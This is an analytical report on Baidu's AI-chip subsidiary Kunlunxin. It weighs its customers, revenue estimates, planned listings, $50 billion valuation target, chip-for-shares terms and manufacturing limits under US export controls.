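Because Kunlunxin started inside Baidu, it had guaranteed orders and could put its chips into large-scale use without first convincing other companies that they worked. But this also left outsiders wondering whether anyone except Baidu would buy them. The new shareholders gave Kunlunxin a stronger reason to seek other customers. Baidu benefits even if the chips only lower its own computing costs, but the new investors benefit only if Kunlunxin becomes more valuable, and a single customer can buy only so many chips.

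Reuters' *知情人士称百度昆仑芯估值接近30亿美元,拟在香港IPO* (5 December 2025) reported that Kunlunxin had recently raised over 2 billion yuan at a valuation of 21 billion yuan, up from 18 billion in the previous round. One of the new investors was a fund belonging to China Mobile, the state-owned phone company. China Mobile also became one of Kunlunxin's most important customers.

### Who buys the chips?

In November 2025, Shen Dou of Baidu's cloud business said Kunlunxin had around a hundred customers or more. Deliveries ranged from a few dozen cards to more than 10,000. Shen named China Merchants Bank, the electricity company China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo. Shen also mentioned an unnamed internet company and an unnamed, very large telecom operator, which 降噪NoNoise identifies as Tencent and China Mobile.

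The largest order with a known value came from China Mobile, which ordered more than 1 billion yuan worth of inference chips from Kunlunxin in 2025. According to TrendForce's summary, the trade publication EE Times China credited Kunlunxin's "CUDA-like" software with winning it a strong share of the procurement. Neither account gives the size of each lot in the tender or Kunlunxin's ranking, so it is hard to tell how large that share was.

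Kunlunxin expected revenue of about 3.5 billion yuan in 2025 and shipped about 116,000 cards, or about 30,000 yuan per card. At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy roughly 33,000 cards. The true number could be quite different, since some of Kunlunxin's revenue may come from complete servers or software, and it may charge Baidu a different price from other customers.

China Mobile's fund invested in Kunlunxin in July 2025, the same year as the order, so China Mobile stands to gain if its chip purchases raise the value of that stake. It also had other reasons to choose a Chinese supplier. 降噪NoNoise describes Chinese-made computing power as a necessity for the telecom operators, and Reuters reported that the P800 had mostly gone to data centres built by state-owned companies and governments. Sales to such customers are good evidence that Kunlunxin can deliver in volume, but weaker evidence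 that a private company with a free choice would pick its chips.

Tencent is more informative in that respect because it is a private company that competes with Baidu in chatbots and cloud computing. One Reuters source and the Southern Metropolis Daily's source inside Kunlunxin identified it as a customer, but neither report gives the size of its order, so it may have bought anything from a test batch to thousands of cards.

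钛媒体's *不缺客户的昆仑芯，为什么上市前要求投资者“捆绑式”采购芯片？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, also lists ByteDance and the shopping company Pinduoduo as Kunlunxin customers. It gives no source for either, so it does not outweigh the denial from ByteDance's side a few hours earlier.

### Selling chips and renting them out

Companies can rent Kunlunxin's chips instead of buying them. Baidu's cloud business offers the chips through a service called GPU cloud, and customers pay for as long as they use it.

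Suppose a bank wants to use 1,000 cards that cost 30,000 yuan each. If it buys them from Kunlunxin, Kunlunxin receives 30 million yuan from an outside customer, most likely on delivery. The bank then has to provide the building, the electricity and the engineers.

If the bank rents the cards instead, Baidu's cloud business first buys them from Kunlunxin for the same 30 million yuan. Baidu doesn't report this payment as revenue, because accountants cancel out sales between a parent company and its subsidiary. At a rent of 1 million yuan a month, Baidu would report 12 million yuan of cloud revenue a year and recover the price of the cards in two and a half years, not counting electricity or staff.

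A bank that buys Kunlunxin's chips is Kunlunxin's customer, but a bank that uses the same chips through Baidu's cloud is Baidu's customer. Fast growth in Baidu's cloud business therefore doesn't mean that Kunlunxin is selling more to outsiders. Baidu's GPU cloud revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and grew 43 percent from the second quarter. Part of that growth may come from Nvidia chips that Baidu already owned.

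Renting out chips ties up much more of Baidu's money than selling them. 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026), a financial news article, notes that a cloud company has to buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity before it earns anything from them, so its profit margins are usually lower than those of an established advertising business. The gross margin of Baidu's general business, which excludes its video subsidiary iQiyi, fell from 47.3 percent to 39.4 percent over the year as cloud revenue replaced advertising. Baidu spent 7.3 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was minus 4.7 billion yuan. Selling chips outright brings in cash straight away, which must be attractive to a company with negative free cash flow.

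Baidu reports Kunlunxin's outside sales only as part of a larger total. On the earnings call of 16 November, Baidu said that GPU cloud, Kunlunxin and pay-per-use access to AI models had together provided more than half of its AI cloud infrastructure revenue, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026). Total AI cloud infrastructure revenue was 8.2 billion yuan, so the three businesses brought in more than 4.1 billion, but Baidu didn't say how much came from chips.

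### Revenue and profit

The best available figures come from Reuters, which saw documents that Kunlunxin prepared for investors. The table also includes the Japanese bank Nomura's estimate for 2026, which 钛媒体 cites.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 billion yuan | Net loss of about 200 million | Reported by Reuters |
| 2025 | More than 3.5 billion | Break-even | Kunlunxin's forecast, made before the year ended |
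| 2026 | 6.6 billion | Not given | Nomura's estimate, raised from 5.4 billion |

If the forecast for 2025 was right, Kunlunxin's revenue grew by at least 75 percent in a year and the company no longer lost money. But a company trying to attract investors has reason to forecast optimistically, and other reports gave lower numbers. In December 2025, short news items on the Chinese technology site DoNews put revenue at over 1 billion yuan in 2024 and over 2 billion in 2025. "Over 2 billion" could include 3.5 billion, but it would be an odd way to describe that figure.

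Kunlunxin would have to grow by almost 90 percent to reach Nomura's 2026 estimate of 6.6 billion yuan. At the previous average price of 30,000 yuan per card, that would be about 220,000 cards. In June, an unnamed person in the Chinese chip industry told 钛媒体 that Kunlunxin had orders for more than 320,000 cards, enough to keep it busy until the end of the year. At the same average price, 320,000 cards would be worth 9.6 billion yuan, almost 50 percent more than Nomura's estimate. Some of the cards may have been for later delivery or cheaper than average, or Nomura may have doubted that Kunlunxin could get enough of them made. The person may also have exaggerated.

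Kunlunxin might grow rapidly without gaining share among Chinese chipmakers. Morgan Stanley expected it to take 7 percent of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2026, against 63 percent for Huawei, according to 배. Kunlunxin already made 7 percent of the cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025 (116,000 of 1.65 million). The two figures are roughly comparable because Morgan Stanley's forecast leaves Nvidia only a small share of the market, though Morgan Stanley may have measured sales in money rather than cards. Kunlunxin would be growing mainly because the market for Chinese chips is growing.

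### Is Baidu still the main customer?

Reports seem to disagree about whether Kunlunxin earns more from Baidu or from outside customers. EE Times China reported in May 2026 that outside customers provided over 50 percent of Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue. The following month, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times said that Kunlunxin "mainly supplies chips to Baidu".

Both statements probably go back to the Reuters article of December 2025, which said that Kunlunxin had "mainly supplied chips to Baidu" but had expanded its outside sales over the past two years. The article also cited two people who expected outside sales to make up more than half of revenue in 2025. The June story repeats the sentence about expanded sales almost word for word, including "past two years", so Reuters seems to have reused it as background. EE Times China's figures for revenue, the 2024 loss and the expected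 break-even also match those from December, so it seems to have presented a forecast by two unnamed people as a result. Later articles that repeat the 50 percent figure, including those by The Next Web and 钛媒体, don't add independent support.

降噪NoNoise gives a different figure for the share of outside customers in 2025, about 40 percent, based on data from an unnamed investment bank. The column appeared in July 2026, so the bank may have known the actual full-year result, but the column doesn't say how the bank arrived at its number.

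On revenue of 3.5 billion yuan, outside customers paid 1.4 billion if their share was 40 percent and 1.75 billion if it was half, a difference of about 350 million. The estimates may differ only because people count sales differently. Baidu's cloud business also sells complete clusters of Kunlunxin chips to other companies. If it first buys the chips from Kunlunxin, one analyst could count them as sales to Baidu and another as sales to the company that ends up owning them. For example, if outsiders bought 1.4 billion yuan worth of chips directly and another 400 million through Baidu, the outside share would be 40 percent by the first method and 51 percent by the second.

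Baidu was almost certainly Kunlunxin's largest customer in 2025, whichever figure is right, because outside sales made up half of the total or less and were split unevenly among many buyers. If Kunlunxin delivered all of China Mobile's order in 2025, China Mobile accounted for 57 to 71 percent of outside sales, and all the other outside customers together spent only 400 to 750 million yuan. However, Kunlunxin could have delivered part of the order in 2026.

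Baidu's filings don't show what share of Kunlunxin's sales goes to outside customers. The announcement of the planned listing, *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board*, contains no sales figures for Kunlunxin, and Baidu's quarterly results don't report Kunlunxin separately. There also seems to be no reliable figure for the outside share in 2026. It may have risen with new customers such as Tencent, but Baidu's own need for chips has been growing quickly too.

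### The plans to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai

On 7 December 2025, two days after the Reuters article, Baidu confirmed in a *Voluntary Announcement* that it was considering a separate listing for Kunlunxin but was still assessing the idea. Kunlunxin applied confidentially to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 1 January 2026. Hong Kong has allowed specialist technology companies to file confidentially since 2025. When a company files this way, investors normally see its prospectus only after the exchange's listing committee has held a hearing on the application.

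One of Baidu's stated aims for the listing was to find outside customers. It expected the listing to raise Kunlunxin's profile among customers and suppliers and help it "negotiate and solicit more business". Baidu also said the listing would let investors judge Kunlunxin separately from Baidu's other businesses and let Kunlunxin raise money in its own name.

In the same document, Baidu called the spin-off "insignificant" to the company and its shareholders, measured by assets, revenue and gross profit. Kunlunxin's expected revenue for 2025 was less than 3 percent of Baidu's 129.1 billion yuan, even before subtracting sales to Baidu itself. The exchange excused Baidu from having to offer its existing shareholders Kunlunxin shares first. Its reasons included the spin-off's insignificance to Baidu and the fact that US law would have required Kunlunxin to register a public offering in the United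 States as well.

Kunlunxin started a second listing process on 7 May 2026, this time for the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. According to TrendForce, the first stage was "listing guidance". In this stage, before the company applies to list, a securities firm prepares its managers and checks its accounts and internal controls, supervised by the securities regulator's regional office. Baidu owned 57.67 percent of Kunlunxin at the time.

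The Hong Kong application has been slow. Such applications lapse after six months unless the company renews them, so Kunlunxin's would have lapsed at the start of July. Chan (2026) reported in *Clogged pipeline* on 2 July that more than 430 companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong and that over 30 from mainland China would reach their deadline within two weeks. A lapse is usually a formality, since the company can file again with updated accounts. There seems to be no public report that Kunlunxin did so, but there might not be one if the application was confidential.

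Baidu's latest update on the listing came from its chief executive, Robin Li. 澎湃新闻's *李彦宏：继续推进昆仑芯上市流程* (2026), published on 17 November, quotes Li as saying that Baidu would continue with the listing and inform the market at a suitable time. In the quoted remarks, he referred to the confidential application from earlier in the year but did not mention a date, a price or the Shanghai plan. In its documents for investors, Kunlunxin had aimed to list by early 2027, so the listing wasn't late yet. Kunlunxin still needed approval from the exchange's listing committee and had to complete a filing with China's securities regulator, and Baidu has reserved the right to call the listing off.

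### What would a listing change?

A Hong Kong prospectus would settle many of the open questions about Kunlunxin. It normally includes about three years of audited accounts and the share of revenue from the largest customer and from the five largest combined. Kunlunxin would also have to describe its continuing business with Baidu, including how they set prices. A buyer such as ByteDance could then see how much Kunlunxin depends on Baidu and whether it makes enough money to keep developing chips. The prospectus might not name every customer, because companies often use labels such as "Customer A" instead.

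A listing would make Kunlunxin more independent in some ways. Kunlunxin could raise money without asking Baidu, and large deals between the two companies would generally need the approval of shareholders other than Baidu. This would make it harder for Baidu to buy chips at unfairly low prices. Kunlunxin's board would also need independent directors.

Baidu would still control Kunlunxin. If new shares made up 10 percent of the enlarged company and Baidu sold none of its own, its stake would fall from 57.67 percent to 51.9 percent. It would drop below half only if the new shares exceeded 13.3 percent of the total, which could happen if Kunlunxin listed in both Hong Kong and Shanghai. Even then, Baidu would be by far the largest shareholder and could probably still choose most of the directors.

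The rules that protect Kunlunxin's other shareholders don't protect its customers in the same way. They would make it difficult for Baidu to underpay for chips, but Baidu could still order a large share of them at a fair price during a shortage, and it would still be a competitor to those customers.

### The $50 billion target

Kunlunxin was seeking a valuation of $50 billion (about 340 billion yuan) in late June 2026, according to The Information. That was far above any valuation at which investors had bought its shares before.

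| Date | Valuation | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 13 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) | Price in a funding round |
| Before the 2025 round | 18 billion yuan | Price in a funding round |
| 2025 | 21 billion yuan ($3 billion) | Price in a funding round |
| May 2026 | HK$100 billion ($12.8 billion) | Top of a range given by analysts |
| Earlier in June 2026 | $14.7 billion | Reported target |
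| 28 June 2026 | $50 billion | Reported target |

Investors would be paying about 16 times as much as in 2025. The target is 97 times Kunlunxin's expected revenue for 2025 and 52 times Nomura's estimate for 2026. Enthusiasm for Chinese chipmakers explains some of the increase. When the GPU designer Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025, its shares opened at more than five times the offering price.

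钛媒体 cites several banks in support of the $50 billion target, but their support is weaker than it looks. The Chinese investment bank CICC's estimate of more than $50 billion is for Baidu's whole AI cloud infrastructure business, of which Kunlunxin is only a part. CICC is also one of the lead banks for the listing, according to The Next Web, and banks in that role usually earn more if the shares sell for more. Haitong International estimated that Kunlunxin could be worth up to three times as much as MetaX, another Chinese GPU designer, but this comparison doesn't establish that MetaX's own price is reasonable.

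Investors don't seem to have accepted the target either. At a valuation of $50 billion, Baidu's stake in Kunlunxin alone would be worth almost $29 billion, while all of Baidu was worth about $36 billion at the time of the report. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose 11 percent over the next two days, but by 17 November the company's value had fallen to about HK$190 billion, or $24 billion, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026).

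This comparison doesn't show what investors think Kunlunxin is worth, because they were clearly applying a large discount to everything Baidu owns, not only its chip business. Baidu also held 276.6 billion yuan (about $40 billion) in cash and investments, which was more than the company's entire market value, though it has debts as well.

### Buying chips to get shares

The Information reported that Kunlunxin wanted investors to buy its chips as well as its shares. If the chip purchase had to be three to seven times the value of the shares, an investor who bought $10 million of shares would also buy $30 million to $70 million of chips. At about $4,400 (30,000 yuan) per card, that is 6,800 to 15,900 cards, or 6 to 14 percent of Kunlunxin's 2025 shipments.

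It's not clear how firm the request was. *Baidu subsidiary Kunlunxin seeks US$50B IPO valuation* (Hess, 2026) calls the purchases a condition of taking part. Two people who attended the investor presentations told 钛媒体 that Kunlunxin would favour investors willing to buy chips, but that the prospectus would not require purchases. An experienced chip investor described the purchases to 降噪NoNoise as an expression of intent, with no fixed amount and no deadline. The two Chinese accounts are more detailed and largely agree, so they are probably closer to what investors heard.

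The rule would also be almost impossible to apply strictly. If Kunlunxin sold a tenth of its shares at a valuation of $50 billion, it would raise $5 billion, and the investors would have to buy at least $15 billion worth of chips. That is more than 15 times Nomura's estimate of Kunlunxin's revenue for 2026. It is also about 3.4 million cards, compared with the 4 million that all suppliers together shipped in China in 2025. Kunlunxin must have planned to apply the ratio to only some investors, spread the purchases over many years, or sell far fewer shares.

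Similar arrangements are apparently common among Chinese chipmakers, but on a smaller scale. An industry source told 钛媒体 that large early investors in such offerings normally buy chips worth 50 to 100 percent of the value of their shares. The source said Kunlunxin had no shortage of customers and had raised the ratio to deter unsuitable investors. Another source said Kunlunxin wanted investors that would use its chips, not purely financial ones. The article also gives the opposite explanation, that Chinese chip companies are raising money faster than they are finding real customers and that Kunlunxin was trying to turn investors into buyers.

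A high ratio does discourage investors who have no use for the chips. Suppose an investor buys $10 million of shares and the price doubles, for a gain of $10 million. If the investor had to buy $30 million of chips and resold them unused, the deal would still be profitable as long as the chips lost less than a third of their value. With $70 million of chips, a loss of just over 14 percent would wipe out the gain. In general, the investor comes out ahead if

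percentage gain on the shares > percentage loss on the chips × ratio of chips to shares

If investors were as excited as they were about Moore Threads, even a ratio of seven might not be enough. If the shares gained 400 percent, the investor could lose up to 57 percent on the chips and still make money. But large early investors in Hong Kong usually have to keep their shares for at least six months, and the price may have fallen by then.

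Such orders would therefore be hard to interpret as evidence of demand. A telecom operator that already planned to buy inference chips might well choose Kunlunxin's to get the shares too. It would use the chips, so its demand for computing power would be real, but without the shares it might have preferred Huawei's. A financial investor might order chips only to get the shares. Some of the interested investors had local government backing and a mandate to invest in AI and semiconductors, according to 钛媒体. Their decisions could depend as much on policy as on the quality of the chips. An expression of intent without an amount or a deadline would not be an order, and Kunlunxin couldn't count it as revenue.

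More convincing evidence would be customers paying for the chips, using them and, above all, ordering more when no shares are on offer. China Mobile could be an early test, since it has bought chips and, through its fund, shares. Repeat orders from Tencent would be even better evidence, because there is no report that it has invested in Kunlunxin.

Chip orders and share prices also risk inflating each other. Promised orders raise expectations of future revenue, which make the shares more valuable and attract more investors, who then promise more orders. 降噪NoNoise calls this a virtuous circle but warns that a problem at any point would spread to the rest. According to The Next Web, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned about related deals on the same weekend as The Information's report. Chipmakers in those deals invest in AI companies that then commit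 to buying their chips. The bank described the terms as "typically poorly disclosed".

Hong Kong's regulators have begun to pay attention to such connections and want the banks that manage share offerings to check whether demand is genuine, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong IPO Filings Detail Investment Ties Among Issuers and Buyers* (2026). The article describes two recent prospectuses that disclosed business or investment ties between the company and its large early investors. If Kunlunxin sells shares to its own customers, its prospectus will probably have to disclose those ties too.

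## Can Baidu get enough chips made to supply ByteDance?

Kunlunxin could probably have supplied ByteDance with 50,000 chips within a year, the number ByteDance discussed buying from Iluvatar. But it would have had to take most of them from other customers or from Baidu's own cloud. Kunlunxin designs its chips but depends on other companies to make them. US export controls restrict its access to foreign manufacturers, above all Samsung, and China's main foundry for advanced chips has more orders than it can fill. Baidu's revenue from renting out accelerators is also growing fast.

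### From design to server

Kunlunxin's engineers send a chip layout to a foundry, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant then mounts a working die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with fine wiring that carries data between them. Another factory puts the package on a card, and a server maker typically installs eight cards in one machine.

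The scarcest part limits how many servers can be built. China has plenty of factories for boards and servers, so the shortages arise earlier in production. Tom's Hardware says the two main bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips are advanced foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Who makes the P800 and the M100?

Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip and packaged it using its Interposer-Cube technology, according to *Samsung Kicks Off Mass Production of AI Chip for Baidu* (Shilov, 2019). Samsung probably made at least some of the P800s too. The best physical evidence comes from a TechInsights teardown, *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026), which found two versions of the package, one made in China and one using Samsung's I-CubeS4, a later version of Interposer-Cube. The two are pin-compatible, so they fit the same card.

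The company that packages a chip may not have made the die inside, and TechInsights' public summary does not name the foundry. Two Chinese columns from July 2026 point to Samsung. 国际投行研究报告's *昆仑芯IPO* (2026), an investment column, says that the P800 uses Samsung's 7-nanometre process. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a reader-contributed column, cites The Information as reporting that Kunlunxin previously relied on Samsung, and adds that Kunlunxin is moving production to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Neither column is a strong source, but together with the Samsung package they make a fairly good case that Samsung made the die.

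There is less evidence about who makes the M100. 快科技 reported that the chip relies on an all-Chinese supply chain, but did not name a manufacturer. SMIC is the most likely foundry because it is the only Chinese one known to make AI chips of this class in volume. The M100's inclusion in China's official list of secure and reliable AI chips is also consistent with a change of foundry. According to the 钛媒体 column, Kunlunxin missed the May 2026 version of the list because it depended on Samsung, and the M100 was added in September.

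However, "all-Chinese" may be a loose description. The investment column also calls the cluster that trained Ernie 5.1 "all-Chinese", although it says Samsung manufactures the P800. SMIC is unlikely to settle the question, because a foundry under US sanctions has good reason to keep quiet about such work. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡* (2026), SMIC has said it doesn't make GPUs or other main AI chips, but SemiAnalysis describes it as the volume manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

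### How US rules reach a chip designed in China

US export controls cover many chips that never pass through the United States. Samsung's factories in South Korea use American tools and software, so under the foreign direct product rule, a powerful enough chip made there needs a US licence before anyone can send it to China. The P800's total processing performance (TPP) exceeds the limit, so Samsung has needed a licence to deliver it since November 2023. Public reports do not show when Samsung delivered P800s or whether it had a licence.

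Foundries used to rely largely on what a customer told them about a chip. Huawei exploited this by ordering Ascend dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the designer is on an approved list or meets certain conditions, which exclude companies headquartered in China. Otherwise the foundry, or an approved packaging company, has to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises somewhat in later years for chips without HBM.

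The P800 would gain little from these exceptions, because its TPP alone is enough to require a licence. The rule makes more difference to future designs. Kunlunxin can't expect a foreign foundry to accept an order for a new chip if it understates the chip's performance or orders through an intermediary. BIS changed the rules for foundries with Chinese customers again in November 2026.

The more lenient review that applies to Nvidia's H200 doesn't help Kunlunxin, because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States. BIS would probably refuse Samsung a licence for the P800, even though the P800's TPP is only about a third of the H200's.

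Memory comes under a separate rule from December 2024. BIS restricts HBM by its bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

Exports of HBM stacks to China need a licence if the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. A typical stack of HBM2E, which came out around 2020, has a bandwidth of 460 gigabytes per second and an area of about 110 square millimetres, which gives 4.2. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The rule covers the three companies that dominate the market, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

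The two versions of the P800 package therefore face different controls. Samsung can put its own HBM into a package in South Korea, but needs a licence to send the finished chip to China. A Chinese packaging plant doesn't have to import a finished chip, but it needs loose HBM stacks, so it has to use old stock or look for a Chinese supplier. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Baidu and Huawei were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the controls. Nobody outside Baidu seems to know how much of its stock is left.

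An order from ByteDance would use up a lot of it. Samsung's I-Cube4 package holds four HBM stacks. If the P800 also has four, each stack has 24 gigabytes, and 50,000 cards would need 200,000 stacks. The M100 would avoid the problem only if its memory is also Chinese. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has been developing HBM, but it started years after the South Korean companies. A shortage of Chinese HBM could help explain why the M100 took so long to reach mass production, though no report gives a reason for the delay.

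The limits on chipmaking tools affect SMIC most. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and it has never been able to ship one to China. The US, the Netherlands and Japan have also restricted many other advanced tools since 2022. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, which have to print the densest layers in several passes. According to the 钛媒体 column, production takes two to three times as long as at TSMC and costs 40 to 50 percent more per wafer. Each extra pass also adds a chance of misalignment or dirt, so fewer chips work.

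US rules could affect ByteDance as a buyer. In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who buys or uses Chinese-designed chips above its performance limits, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, may be breaking US law, because those chips were probably made with American technology and without a licence. The P800 is above the limits too, but ByteDance already uses Huawei's chips, so the warning doesn't seem to have deterred it.

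### What would a Pentagon listing change?

The US Defense Department publishes a list of what it calls Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. In February 2026, it posted a new version that included Baidu and withdrew it the same day. Whatever Baidu's status since then, being on the list does not itself ban exports to a company.

The law mainly restricts the department's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026, the department has not been allowed to sign new contracts with companies on the list, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. The listing does not bar Samsung from making chips for Baidu, ByteDance from buying them, or American investors from holding Baidu's shares. It may still make banks and suppliers more cautious, which would be unwelcome to Baidu as it prepares to take its chip business public.

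The Commerce Department's Entity List is much more serious. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to any company on it, and SMIC has been listed since December 2020.

### How many chips can Kunlunxin get?

The share of dies on a wafer that work is called the yield, and it is especially important for AI chips because they are so large. If defects fall at random, a simple model gives

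yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre. The US investment bank Goldman Sachs assumes that SMIC's yield on advanced processes is 23 percent in 2026, rising to 50 percent in 2030, while TSMC's is above 90 percent, according to 虎嗅网. If the 23 percent applied to a die of 665 square millimetres, D would be 0.22. A 400-square-millimetre die made on the same line would then have a yield of 41 percent. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which 18 would work, or 143 of the smaller ones, of which 59 would.

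These are roughly the sizes of the dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C and newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because it was going to depend more on SMIC. Kunlunxin would have the same reason to keep the M100 small.

The 钛媒体 column says SMIC's yield had already passed 50 percent in 2025, more than twice Goldman's figure for 2026. The two estimates may refer to different chips or count partly working dies differently.

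Even with the lower yield, 50,000 dies of the larger size would take only about 2,700 wafers. According to the column, Huawei gets 15,000 wafers a month from SMIC's most advanced volume line, or 43 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 35,000 a month. The column elsewhere gives 70,000 as a target for the end of the year. At 35,000 wafers a month, the order would need about 8 percent of one month's production. It could need several times as much if more dies failed in packaging, but SMIC could still physically make the chips.

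Kunlunxin's harder problem is getting manufacturing capacity at SMIC. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has said that the company allocates scarce capacity first according to past commitments with customers, and does not favour a newcomer that offers a higher price. 虎嗅网 reports that orders filled the schedule until the end of 2026. Huawei has a five-year contract, according to the 钛媒体 column, and Cambricon gets another 9 to 11 percent of the line. If Kunlunxin did rely on Samsung until recently, it is a newcomer at SMIC.

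Several estimates cover how many chips Kunlunxin and its competitors can deliver. The US bank JPMorgan expected Kunlunxin's revenue to reach $1.1 billion in 2026, according to 国际投行研究报告. The table converts that forecast and Nomura's into a number of cards at 30,000 yuan each, roughly the average price in 2025.

| Year | What the figure counts | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cards from all Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million | IDC |
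| 2025 | Huawei's cards | 812,000 | IDC |
| 2025 | Cards from T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | IDC |
| 2025 | Kunlunxin's cards | 116,000 | IDC |
| 2026 | Kunlunxin's cards | about 220,000 | Nomura's revenue forecast |
| 2026 | Kunlunxin's cards | about 250,000 | JPMorgan's revenue forecast |
| 2026 | Kunlunxin's orders | more than 320,000 | Unnamed person in the chip industry |
| 2026 | AI chips SMIC can make | about 2.6 million | 钛媒体 column |
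| 2026 | Demand for Chinese AI chips | about 4.2 million | 钛媒体 column |

The figures for 2026 are much less reliable than IDC's for 2025. JPMorgan's forecast reportedly represents sixfold growth, which would put Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue at about 1.2 billion yuan, a third of what the company expected. The column does not include the calculation behind its figure of 2.6 million chips. SMIC's capacity also differs from China's total output, since some Chinese cards contain dies made on older processes or by foreign foundries.

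An order of 50,000 would equal 20 to 23 percent of the cards the two banks forecast Kunlunxin might ship in 2026. If Kunlunxin already had orders for 320,000, it was short of chips before ByteDance asked for any. It had also committed some of its output to China Mobile, whose tender covered both 2025 and 2026. Investors who agreed to buy chips along with Kunlunxin's shares would compete for the same supply.

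### Did the shortage ease in the second half of 2026?

In May 2026, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, forecast that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of the year, according to the Reuters story in ARY News. Shen Dou was less hopeful when Baidu presented its second-quarter results in August. He said China's supply of AI chips would probably remain limited for some time, ServerNews reported.

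Both men had a stake in the subject. Tencent's investors wanted to know when it would have enough chips to expand its AI services, while Shen was explaining why customers would want to buy Kunlunxin's chips. Their forecasts are compatible, because supply can grow quickly and still fall short of demand.

That seems to be roughly what happened, although shipment figures for the second half aren't available yet. Baidu's GPU cloud revenue rose 43 percent from the second quarter to the third, which would have required 43 percent more chips if prices and the share of chips in use had stayed the same. The true increase was probably smaller, since Goldman Sachs attributes part of the cloud business's improvement to better use of existing chips, according to a promotional feature published by Caixin.

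Customers were still acting as if chips were scarce. 虎嗅网 reported in October that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, would accept Huawei cards at twice the price and saw production capacity as the only obstacle. Goldman said more of Baidu's GPU cloud customers were paying in advance and signing longer contracts. Kunlunxin's M100 was also unavailable for most of the second half. Shen's forecast has therefore held up better than Mitchell's, at least for a company that hoped to buy from Kunlunxin.

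Supply may improve in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei's move into its own factories to free capacity at SMIC for other chip designers. Robin Li said in November that Baidu would increase its chip production as China's semiconductor supply chain matured, though 澎湃新闻 reported that he meant the long term.

Goldman expects the shortage to last much longer. It estimates that Chinese foundries fell 92 percent short of the country's demand for advanced wafers in 2025 and will still be 34 percent short in 2035, when they will have capacity for 410,000 wafers a month against demand for 619,000. Even with supply growing by 46 percent a year and demand by 17 percent, a gap that large takes a long time to close. The figures include advanced chips other than AI accelerators, and a ten-year forecast is highly uncertain.

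### Should Baidu sell, use or rent out its chips?

Baidu can use a Kunlunxin card for its own search engine and Ernie models, rent it out through its cloud, or let Kunlunxin sell it. During a shortage, each card sold to ByteDance leaves one fewer for Baidu's own products and cloud customers.

Renting out chips has become much more attractive. GPU cloud revenue grew 184 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026, 283 percent in the second and 191 percent in the third. Over the year to the third quarter, Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure revenue grew by about 4 billion yuan, while revenue from all its AI businesses grew by 3.6 billion, so its other AI businesses together shrank slightly. According to the Caixin feature, the three customers with the largest GPU cloud contracts all renewed for several years, one for six times as long as before. These contracts make the revenue more secure,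 but they also make it hard for Baidu to take the cards back and sell them.

Whether renting pays better than selling depends largely on how often the cards are in use. The card in the earlier bank example sells for 30,000 yuan or rents for 1,000 yuan a month. With its share of the server and cooling, it might draw 650 watts, which costs about 2,850 yuan a year at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If customers rent it all the time, it brings in 9,150 yuan a year after electricity. Five years of that income is worth about 34,700 yuan today, discounted at 10 percent a year. If customers rent it only 80 percent of the time, the figure falls to 25,600 yuan.

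Baidu would therefore need to keep the card rented about 90 percent of the time to match the sale price, and more to cover staff and buildings as well. The rent is an assumption, so this shows only that renting and selling can bring in similar amounts. A shortage favours renting, because few cards stand idle. Baidu's negative free cash flow favours selling, although advance payments from cloud customers reduce that advantage.

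Baidu's partial ownership of Kunlunxin also affects the choice. At the same price, Kunlunxin makes the same profit on a card whether it sells to ByteDance or to Baidu's cloud, and Baidu shares that profit with the other shareholders. But any further profit from renting out the card goes to Baidu's cloud alone. So when renting is profitable, Baidu has reason to send scarce cards to its own cloud, while Kunlunxin's other shareholders would probably prefer it to win a famous outside customer.

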